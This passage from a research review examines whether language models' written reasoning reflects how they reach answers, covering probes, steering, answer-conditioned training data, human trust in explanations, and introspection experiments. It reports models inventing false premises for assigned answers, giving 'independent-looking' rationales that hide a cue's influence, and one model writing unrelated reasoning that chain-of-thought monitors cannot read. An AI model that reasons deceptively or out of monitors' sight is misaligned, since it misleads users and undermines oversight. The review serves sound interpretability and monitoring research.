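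Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to look for the influence of hints in three small models from different developers. They asked multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense, and hinted at each option in turn. The models switched to the hinted option most often when the hint was a prefilled answer and least often when it was in formatting tags. They were most likely to resist hints on algebra problems and to follow them on common-sense questions.

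The researchers then used a keyword filter to discard responses that mentioned the hint, and trained probes on the rest. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could separate motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%. The AUC is how often a probe ranks the two correctly when given one run in which the model would switch and one in which it would not.

They also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, then judged whether the answer would have been different without the hint. This comparison covered only responses that gave the hinted answer, so the task was to tell motivated responses from aligned ones, where the answer would have been the same without the hint. The probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which had read all of it. A second probe,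 applied at the end of the reasoning, did better than GPT-5-nano on all three models, though only slightly on Llama.

So the activations held information about the hint's influence that GPT-5-nano could not get from the text. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the researchers trained the probes on many labelled examples from the same model, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. A stronger model might do better from the text.

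The probes may have detected the motivated models' uncertainty rather than answers they had already chosen. A model that is unsure of an answer is presumably easier to sway, so a probe that detected uncertainty would predict switching even if the model had not chosen anything yet. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the switch. The uncertainty explanation would fit the gradual drift that Macar and colleagues found, in which a hint biases many small steps, because a model could be easy to sway from the start and still form its answer along the way.

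Mirtaheri and Belkin used another set of probes to recover which option the hint had named. In one example, Qwen, one of the three models, answered general-knowledge questions after an expert's remark. At one of its middle layers, the probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Midway through the reasoning, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer, although its text never mentions the hint.

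The probes could usually recover the hinted option even when the model rejected it, so the trace at the end is not simply the model's chosen answer. But this also means the trace does not show that the hint affected the answer, since the model may retain a hint without using it.

### Pushing a model towards an answer

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers can change it. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of *w* to the activations at every word after the prompt, a technique called steering. If *x* is the original list of numbers and *α* is the strength of the push, the model continues from

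*x* + *αw*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so the experiment also included random pushes of equal size at right angles to *w*. Pushing along *w* changed more answers, especially in the two largest models, where the random pushes changed few.

The reasoning adapted to the new answer in two main ways. Sometimes the model invented a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and argued correctly from there. Other times its premises were true but did not support its conclusion. For example, a model asked which planet spins faster might list the correct rotation periods for Jupiter and Saturn and then answer "Saturn". These cases suggest that the answer can bypass the written reasoning altogether. When the model was pushed harder, more responses had both faults, which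 looks more like a general breakdown.

The experiment can't show whether the push changed an earlier commitment or only the final word, because the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its answer. They say that stopping the push just before the answer would help distinguish the two. The invented premises are better evidence of an earlier commitment, since a push on the final word alone would not explain why the model had already started to write false claims that supported it.

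*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* found something similar in three families of models. As a model reads the options, its activations at the last few word fragments of each option and the punctuation after it encode whether the model treats that option as correct. When the researchers changed these activations to favour another option, the model made up reasoning to support it.

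Steering assigns the model an answer without leaving any instruction or hint in the text, rather like swapping a photograph someone has chosen. The model then defends that answer as fluently as one it reached itself. This gives some support to the idea that one process explains both reached and assigned answers, because the direction that carries the model's own answer also works when somebody else sets it. But a person holding a swapped photograph can describe what is in it, whereas the steered model often had to invent its evidence.

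It is also uncertain what the direction represents. When Cox and colleagues translated it into the words it most encouraged, they mostly got general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions, rather than option labels. The "pre-committed answer" may therefore be closer to an immediate impression that something is wrong with the sentence. If so, an explanation of what is wrong may be a fair account of where the answer came from, even though the model wrote it afterwards.

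The results may not fully apply to models trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues tested one such model and found that probes had some success at predicting its answer, but steering rarely changed it. They still expect such models to reason after the fact, because it saves effort. A model that is already confident of an answer gains little by deriving it again, and if it makes a mistake while doing so, its first answer may be more reliable than the one it derives.

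### When the task fixes the answer

How early a model settles on an answer depends heavily on the task. Cox and colleagues' probes were weakest on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. Writing out the reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, the largest model they tested, from 65.4% to 89.6% on that task, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. The work on altered options likewise found less after-the-fact reasoning in multi-step mathematics.

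In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied when models reach their answers, using arithmetic problems in which some values depend on others. For example, given "A = 2 + 3, B = A + 4, C = B + 6. What is C?", a model might have the value of A before it starts to write but need the written steps to get C. Kudo and colleagues found that models solved simple parts before the chain of thought and did the longer calculations during it. A single response can therefore contain both an explanation of a result the model already had and a real calculation.

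This suggests that reached and assigned answers should differ most on hard questions. On an easy question, a model has its own answer almost immediately, so it writes its reasons with an answer available whether or not it was given a hint. On a hard one, it has to work out the answer as it writes unless a hint gives it a candidate from the start. The cosine question is an extreme case, because the model could not work forward at all but needed only one division to work backward. However, hard questions don't always make hints more effective. The models that Mirtaheri and Belkin tested resisted hints most often on algebra, perhaps because a calculation gave them an answer to compare with the hint.

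### Reasoning that leaves no text

All this assumes that a model has to write out its reasoning when a problem gets hard enough. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* drew attention to a looping design in OpenAI's forthcoming model. An ordinary language model passes its activations through each of its layers once before it writes the next word. A looped model can send them through some layers several times, which adds computation that doesn't appear in the text.

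Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. How much reasoning a model can hide depends on how much it can work out between one written word and the next, and looping is not the only way to increase that. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays the argument that a model with 32 layers looped twice is no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers used once, and Raschka notes that making a model larger can have the same effect as looping it.

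Even doubling a model's depth may matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate that 1.3 times as many layers would double the length of task a model can do without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. On that estimate, twice as many layers would make the tasks about six times as long, though looping the same layers probably adds less than new ones would. The post also quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's worry that the number of loops could be low for now but easy to increase.

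OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more direct evidence. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. Some of these tasks required an immediate number, so the model could not do the working elsewhere in its output. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task Astra could do without written reasoning might have grown about tenfold. OpenAI did not plan to offer users the mode with reasoning switched off.

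Astra could also write reasoning that had nothing to do with its answer. In one test, researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. When its chain of thought ran to about a thousand word fragments, Astra followed such rules about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was quite confident that architecture changes had not caused the increase, but found that it correlated with the growing ability to answer without written reasoning.

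In some of the other tests, Astra gave misleading reasoning without being asked to. In one about patients' opinions on health questions, a cue in the prompt shifted its answers, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although its final answers cited the cue more often.

However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the steps of a problem inside unrelated text when it needed to write those steps down. METR found that models show their working when a clue is hard to decipher. That should therefore hold for hard enough clues, but a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning will decipher more of them that way. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives models' growing ability to work without written reasoning as one of several reasons why OpenAI can rely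 less on reading chains of thought.

If this continues, more of the answers that models reach themselves will resemble the 36 + 59 case, where the result is correct and the explanation is sensible but doesn't describe the computation the model used. Cutting or corrupting the text will reveal less, because models will do less of their reasoning in it. Researchers could still use probes to look for a hint's influence, and Pachocki proposes training monitors that read a model's internals as well as its text. Both methods require access to the activations, which a developer has but an ordinary user of a commercial model does not.

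## Can a reader tell from the text?

An ordinary user has only the text of an explanation to go on. Developers are often in a similar position when they collect explanations to train new models on. Many of those explanations come from models that already had the answer, since developers commonly supply it and ask for the reasoning. It matters to both users and developers whether a reader can recognise this answer-conditioned reasoning from the text.

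### Why developers supply the answer

Questions with known answers are plentiful, but worked solutions are scarce because people have to write them. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a small language model, GPT-J, write its own solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process. The model learned nothing from questions it kept failing, so for those the researchers marked the correct option in the prompt and asked again, a step they called rationalization. They removed the mark before training, so the example looked as if the model had found the answer unaided.

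This step raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on multiple-choice questions about common sense, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on grade-school mathematics. The only check on the reasoning was whether it ended in the right answer, and some bad reasoning passed. In some explanations, the model wrote that the answer must have the property named in the question and that its chosen option had it, without explaining why.

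Another problem is that the model has both the question *Q* and the answer *A* when it writes the reasoning *R*, so it draws from *p*(*R* | *Q*, *A*). After training, it will have only the question and must draw from *p*(*R* | *Q*). A model that has the answer "Jupiter" may begin by confirming that Jupiter's rotation period is short. A model without the answer can imitate that opening only if it can already identify which planet to check.

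Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how training on solutions written to reach a given answer affects a model's performance. They had a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, write two solutions to each of 935 mathematics problems, one from the question alone and one with the answer in the prompt and an instruction to reach it. All the solutions they kept ended with the correct answer. They then trained one copy of the model on each set. On a test of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the other scored 78.9%. The gap was 27 points on olympiad problems, but there was none on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science.

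Giving the model the answer only for problems it had failed, as Zelikman and colleagues did, still lowered the score by 4 points. Their own model did gain from this step, perhaps because it started out much weaker and because its largest gain came on multiple-choice questions.

Most of the loss came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but asked the model to derive it first, the loss on the competition problems fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, it was about one point. A model can therefore be shown the answer and still write much the same reasoning as it would have without it.

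### An early answer as a warning sign

Some of the difference was visible in the text. Lee and colleagues found that 41.9% of the solutions written towards a known answer stated it within the first twentieth of the reasoning, compared with 13.3% of the others. If a reader had an equal mix of the two and flagged every solution that stated the answer that early, about 76% of the flagged solutions would have been written towards a known answer. The reader would still miss 58% of the solutions written that way.

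The sign is also easy to remove. The researchers took the solutions that stated the answer early, deleted the line where it first appeared, and trained on the rest. That line was typically about 1.4% of the text, but deleting it recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. The edited solutions still came from a model that was writing towards a known answer, but a reader would have less reason to suspect that.

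A different instruction may prevent the sign from appearing. In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked a small model to act as a tutor and explain 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. One version of the prompt included a private answer key and an instruction to write as if deriving the answer from the problem. They cut off each explanation at several points and made the model answer immediately.

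After the first tenth of an explanation written with the answer key, the model gave the right answer 99.7% of the time if the key was still in the prompt. With the key removed, the same opening led to the right answer only 12.6% of the time, about the same as the 11.3% for explanations written without a key, so the early answers came almost entirely from the prompt. On the 746 problems where both explanations reached the right answer, there was no clear difference in how early the text revealed it.

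The key did influence the tutor, however. When the researchers replaced it with a number one too high, the tutor's accuracy was 61.3%, down from 78.2% with no key, and 272 of its 387 wrong answers matched the false key. A student could catch many of these by checking the arithmetic, because correct working does not lead to the wrong number. But an explanation written from a correct key may contain no such mistake.

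### Three measures of dependence on the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed three ways to measure how strongly a piece of reasoning depends on the answer. Their questions came from chatbot users, so each answer was a full written response.

The simplest measure is word overlap. It ignores common words and words that already appear in the question, then calculates how much of the answer's remaining vocabulary also appears in the reasoning:

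overlap = Σ idf(*w*) · min(tf*ᴿ*(*w*), tf*ᴬ*(*w*)) / Σ idf(*w*) · tf*ᴬ*(*w*).

The sums run over the remaining answer words *w*. The terms tf*ᴿ* and tf*ᴬ* count how often a word appears in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf gives more weight to rare words. Anyone who has both texts can calculate the measure.

Another measure follows the model's uncertainty as it writes. Entropy, *H*, is 2 bits when four next words are equally likely and 1 bit when only two are. If seeing the answer narrows four possibilities to two, it has removed 1 bit of uncertainty at that point. The measure averages this drop over all *T* word fragments of the reasoning:

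step dependence = (1/*T*) Σ [*H*(next | *Q*, *R* so far) − *H*(next | *Q*, *A*, *R* so far)].

The remaining measure is how far the finished reasoning makes the answer predictable. If *ℓ* is the average log-probability of the answer per word fragment, then

predictability = [*ℓ*(*A* | *Q*, *R*) − *ℓ*(*A* | *Q*)] / −*ℓ*(*A* | *Q*),

with any result below 0 or above 1 set to the nearer limit. Suppose the model gives the answer an average of −4 bits per fragment from the question alone, which corresponds to a probability of one in sixteen. If the reasoning raises that to −1 bit, or one in two, the score is (−1 + 4)/4, or 0.75. The reasoning has removed three-quarters of the surprise.

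Sound reasoning should make its conclusion more predictable, so a high score of this last kind is not suspicious in itself. An accurate list of the planets' rotation periods makes "Jupiter" almost certain whether or not the writer had the answer beforehand. The scores are more useful for comparing ways of producing reasoning for the same answers.

### Telling the model not to reveal the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tried this instruction and a more forceful version. The table gives their scores, with lower scores meaning less dependence on the answer. They scaled the scores using reference texts, such as reasoning written without the answer.

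| How the model wrote the reasoning | Word overlap | Step dependence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request to explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Wrote an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction slightly reduced word overlap but raised step dependence by about a tenth. Someone comparing only the words would think the reasoning had become a little more independent of the answer, but as measured by step dependence, the answer was shaping it more. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then cannot stop. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

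That explanation is plausible, but the scores show only that the text depends on the answer, not that the model is monitoring itself. The rise may also depend on the choice of measure. An entropy measure that the researchers have since replaced gave 10.9 for the ordinary request, 10.7 for the instruction and 11.5 for the forceful version.

Their remedy is to have the model first write a skeleton, which is a list of steps with labels such as planning, retrieval, inference and evaluation. Each step has a short description that leaves out the values, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton, with the answer still in view. All three scores fell with this method.

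The skeletons also produced better training data. On a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary answer-conditioned reasoning and 56.3 after training on reasoning from skeletons. It scored 59.5 when the researchers first trained the model that wrote the reasoning to use the format reliably. But on a hard mathematics competition, its score fell from 70.0 before this training to 33.3 with ordinary reasoning and 44.2 with the best skeleton version. The training data contained little mathematics at that level, so having the answer in view may not explain the whole fall.

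Peng and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read 500 examples alongside the answers and score how far the answer seemed to drive the reasoning. Telling the model that wrote the reasoning not to reveal the answer raised Claude's average score from 3.56 to 3.59 but lowered GPT-5.4's from 4.48 to 4.38. Both gave clearly lower scores, 2.70 and 3.04, to reasoning from the best skeleton version. Their scores therefore agreed on a large difference in the text, but not on the smaller one that the entropy measure detected.

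### Bad explanations of right answers

If a model could always reconstruct good reasons for a correct answer, readers would have less need to know whether it had worked the answer out itself. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether models can do this on questions that require combining several facts. The researchers first checked which questions each model could answer on its own. They then supplied the correct answer, sometimes with supporting evidence, and compared the model's explanation with reference reasoning.

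The explanations often failed to match the reference, even on questions the model had answered correctly without help. They typically left out facts, contained faulty reasoning or added irrelevant material. Giving the model the evidence helped substantially on one set of questions, HotpotQA, but less consistently on another, MuSiQue. A mismatch is not always an error, because there may be more than one valid way to reach an answer. But an informed reader can find missing facts and faulty steps, and these appeared whether or not the model could have reached the answer itself.

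Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, found similar faults in explanations of answers that models had chosen themselves. Each model answered first and explained afterwards. Their method, MATCHA, adds stray words and fragments that are likely to disrupt the explanation but leave the answer unchanged. In one case, three children had 9, 5 and 2 balloons. The model correctly answered 16, but in its explanation it counted a stray fragment, "amps-bal", as a fourth child with 2 balloons, reached 18, and then noted the contradiction.

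When stray words were added to questions the five small models had answered correctly, the models kept the right answer but gave an explanation that a judging model marked as wrong for an average of 4% to 14% of those questions. The rate was generally lower on single-step arithmetic than on multi-step arithmetic and common-sense questions. Some of the altered questions had the same effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Choosing the words carefully made only a modest difference. On multi-step arithmetic, random insertions had this effect on one model 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method.

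The errors included false calculations, such as 20/3 = 5, and invented facts. A reader can catch these by checking each step, but will miss them by stopping at the right answer. Language models that grade other models' work may make the same mistake. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested them on mathematics solutions with a right answer and a trivial flaw in the reasoning. Some leading models scored as low as 48%, although they could solve the problems almost perfectly. They often solved the problem themselves and, when the answers matched, did not check the steps carefully. People were only 6% worse at grading such problems than at solving them.

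### How people respond to convincing explanations

People do worse when they cannot check the steps. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and the explanations differed between groups. Those who saw an explanation also rated whether it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

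| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| R1's own reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Another model's case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The last column shows how often people found an explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. They rated explanations from DeepSeek V3 highest, even though V3 was a different model that had been given R1's answer and argued for it. They rated R1's own reasoning lowest. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, such ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

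The figures on acceptance are less clear. R1's own reasoning made people more willing to accept right answers but no more willing to accept wrong ones. This suggests that it informed them somewhat, although Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a seven-point gap.

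Other tests of two-sided arguments are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. Measured in log-odds, they moved about a third less towards the model's guess than other participants did, but the researchers found no evidence that the arguments made them more accurate. These participants had become more cautious about the model's right guesses as well as its wrong ones.

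Explanations can help people catch mistakes when they have what they need to check the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. With the AI's answer alone, participants agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With a language model's explanation as well, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%, so participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The explanations may have helped because LSAT questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, so readers can compare each step with the question.

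### Reading how the steps depend on each other

A reader might instead try to work out which steps affected what the model wrote later. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this with 80 university graduates in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. Participants read part of a model's reasoning about an easy arithmetic problem, with one sentence marked as the target. They then chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if the researchers deleted it and let the model continue.

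Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific education nor experience with AI made a significant difference. When at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, it was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, a boy runs several 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead began a sentence about what it should find first. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres.

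The example also shows a limit of the test. Deleting a remark can change what a model writes next without changing the facts its final answer depends on. Participants may have understood the argument and still failed to predict how the model would continue. The result is a bigger problem for someone who reads the text as a record of how the model reached its answer than for someone who only wants to know whether the argument is good.

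### What requires access to the model

A careful reader can find false premises, arithmetic mistakes, circular reasoning and an answer that appears before any work in the text. These faults are good reasons to doubt an argument, but they are poor evidence of where the answer came from. The models in the MATCHA experiments gave faulty explanations of answers they had chosen themselves, while Shen and colleagues' tutor was given the answer key and its explanations showed hardly any sign of it.

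Someone who can rerun the model can learn more from a counterfactual test, like the one Shen and colleagues ran with the wrong key. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the person running it must know what to change. A student who doesn't know the tutor has an answer key can't run it.

Other tests require the model's probabilities. Peng and colleagues' step measure compares its uncertainty at every word with and without the answer in view. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, instead compare the probability of the answer after the reasoning, *p*, with its probability when they tell the model not to reason, *q*:

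necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is about 0.91. If the probability is 0.9 both times, the score is 0, because the model did not need the reasoning. A low score can mean that the prompt supplied the answer or that the question was easy. To help separate these cases, Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a model could rarely do without written reasoning. They also trained a test model on prompts that contained the answer, to have a known case of reasoning written afterwards. Researchers who also have access to the activations can use probes to look for a hint that the text never mentions.

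Developers who generate the reasoning themselves have an easier option because they have the prompts. Lee and colleagues advise them to leave the answer out of the prompt and to check how the model produced its reasoning as well as whether it reaches the right answer.

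## Can a model tell which answers were its own?

If a user asks a model "Why did you say that?", the answer is part of the text the model is continuing, and that text is the same whether the model wrote the answer or a researcher inserted it as a prefill. A model with only the text to go on has to guess at its reasons, and if it never chose the answer, any reason it gives for choosing it is wrong. People who are asked why they chose a photograph, after it has been secretly swapped for another, are in much the same position.

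However, a model has more than the text to go on. It computes activations as it processes each word, and it stores some of the results for use in processing later words. If a model was about to write "Jupiter" when somebody inserted "Saturn", the stored results may still contain traces of "Jupiter". Several experiments have tested whether models use such traces when they explain an answer.

### An odd word in the model's turn

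In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) counts a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different report. If a model calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so, the report is accurate but not grounded. The state must also influence the report internally, rather than through the model's earlier output. A model fails this condition if it infers that somebody tampered with it from reading its own strange answers. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the push may have made it say the word without this step. Lindsey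 has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

In the prefill experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind as it read. Lindsey then put a random word, such as "bread", in the model's answer and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the inserted answer. To get this pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. When Lindsey asked the same question as before, the model was more likely to say that it had meant to write "bread".

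Each test used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model had disowned the word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned it significantly less often when Lindsey added the matching pattern at layers slightly past the middle of the model. As controls, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word, or added the matching pattern too late, while the model was reading the follow-up question. The late pattern had no similar effect. Of the nine Claude models tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 changed their replies the most, and many of the others changed theirs less.

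The models' replies therefore depended partly on their activations before the inserted word, which the text alone does not show. But the experiment doesn't establish that the models used a record of what they had intended to say. The added pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that a model working out again what it would have said arrived at "bread". Lindsey checked whether the models could still copy out the sentence correctly, but a model can do that and still associate the sentence with the wrong thing.

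The experiment also shows how easily this kind of self-knowledge can go wrong. After the change to its activations, Opus 4.1 accepted a word it had not chosen and made up a reason for it. In the "bread" conversation, it noticed that the reason was bizarre and backed away from it. In another conversation, it confidently gave a more plausible reason.

In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that someone might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept only about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection.

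Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that noticing an injection shows that a model monitors its own states. They added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without changing its activations. Four models with downloadable weights often reported an injection in these trials, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. The models may only have detected something unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the same test on Claude, because only Anthropic can change its activations. The prefill experiment is less open to this objection. The injection made the model more willing to accept the prefilled word, whereas mere sensitivity to anything unusual should have made it more suspicious.

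### Comparing the answer with a plan

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) tried to find out what a model compares an inserted answer with. They gave Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and ran each one 50 times. The version trained as an assistant wrote about the same topic much more often than the version without that training, so its topic was apparently set before it wrote anything.

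They then started the model's answer for it, with words such as "Haggis is", and had it report at the end whether the opening had been prefilled. On the five topics where it reliably detected short prefills, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that the opening was not its own.

To find out what this verdict depended on, the researchers replaced the results the model had stored while reading the request with results from a request to describe haggis. They left the text unchanged, along with everything the model had stored while writing its answer. The probability fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four topics. They also tested the reverse case, in which the model had picked a food freely and correctly denied any prefill, and found that the same replacement could make it report one. This worked on all eight topics, though on some it depended on when they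 made the change.

The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just as the model began to assess it. The model therefore seems to make the comparison only when it needs to report on the answer.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic while reading the request and later compares the text with it. The false alarms have a simpler explanation, though. A model that has stored the results of reading "Describe haggis" could detect that an answer about pizza doesn't fit, even without a stored plan. But this doesn't explain how the model detected the original prefill, since haggis is a valid answer to "Think of a food". For that, it needed either a record of the food it had picked or a way to work out again what it would have picked.

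Models also respond to their own text in a way they do not report. G. and Lindsey found that Llama predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading similar answers from other models. Part of Llama's activations tracked how surprising the latest word was, and this signal explained some of the difference. To test whether the verdict about prefills used the same signal, they changed only that part of the activations, and the verdict stayed the same. Changing the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore register an inserted answer as surprising without using that surprise when it reports where the answer came from.

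### How often models notice

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recognise inserted text about trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same preference across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for or against that preference into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. They recorded whether the model went back to its usual preference, and separately asked the model whether all the text in its turns was its own.

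Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its preference, depending on where they were, and it never flagged its own text. The way the researchers asked made a large difference, and with the most effective prompt, the model flagged 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

Flagging an insertion and resisting it often came apart, as these figures for Opus 4.5 show:

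| Where the researchers inserted the text | Flagged it but went along with it | Did not flag it but went back to its usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

A model that returns to its usual preference may just be answering the question again, so this is weak evidence that it recognised the insertion. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they resisted it. Spotting an unfamiliar style may give the right result, but it does not require any memory of writing the answer.

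Other cues could mislead models. Wang and colleagues showed models records of attempts at software tasks and asked each model whether it had written them. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful attempts. In another test, the researchers' software had left hidden formatting tags in messages by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign of who had written the text, and its answers changed substantially after the researchers removed the tags.

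Asking a model whether someone inserted text also tells it that this might have happened. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested for unprompted reactions instead. Nineteen models with downloadable weights answered simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", the test program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", before the model continued. Each model answered 100 questions with each of 101 replacement words, for 10,100 trials.

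Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. Even so, all 19 models had more difficulty predicting their next words after a substitution. The models with the largest increase in difficulty were not the ones that flagged the odd word most often. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest increase and flagged the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had an increase only a third as large and flagged it in 46%.

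When the models did comment, they usually gave an innocent explanation. One said it had been trying to be playful. Another, asked how many letters are in the English alphabet, suggested the user had made a typo. A third apologised for writing "rowboat" and said what it had meant to write instead. Such explanations would usually be right, since typos and jokes are much more common in text than interference with a writer's words partway through a sentence.

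The test was hard for the models because the program went on replacing "the" in any comment they made about the problem, and most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word. All the models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card. The surprise is not evidence of self-knowledge, since a stray "scarf" would make almost any text harder to predict.

### Choice blindness in models

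Wu ran the closest test to the swapped photographs. Fifteen models were given pairs of chatbot responses and asked which one was better, and Wu then misreported their choice. If a model had picked response B and explained why, the next message might be "Great, so you preferred Response A", followed by a request to say what made A stronger. For comparison, Wu used the same wording but named the response the model had actually picked. In a third condition, Wu reported the choice correctly but openly pressed the model to change it. Each model saw 200 pairs in each condition.

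Nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time, and did so more often when their original preference was weak. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised response A for describing the materials vaguely. When told it had preferred A, it called A clear and focused.

Most of the models did much better than people, but they had an easier task, because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. A person in the photograph experiment would also do better with a written note of which face they had picked. Wu therefore repeated the test with the reasons removed, leaving only the letter of the chosen response in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false report 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, even though the letter was still there. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell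 in one, while six still detected nearly every false report.

A model that corrects the user after rereading its own answer has not introspected by Lindsey's standard, because any other reader of the conversation could find the answer the same way. Rereading is enough to reject a false report of what the model chose, but not to explain why the model made that choice.

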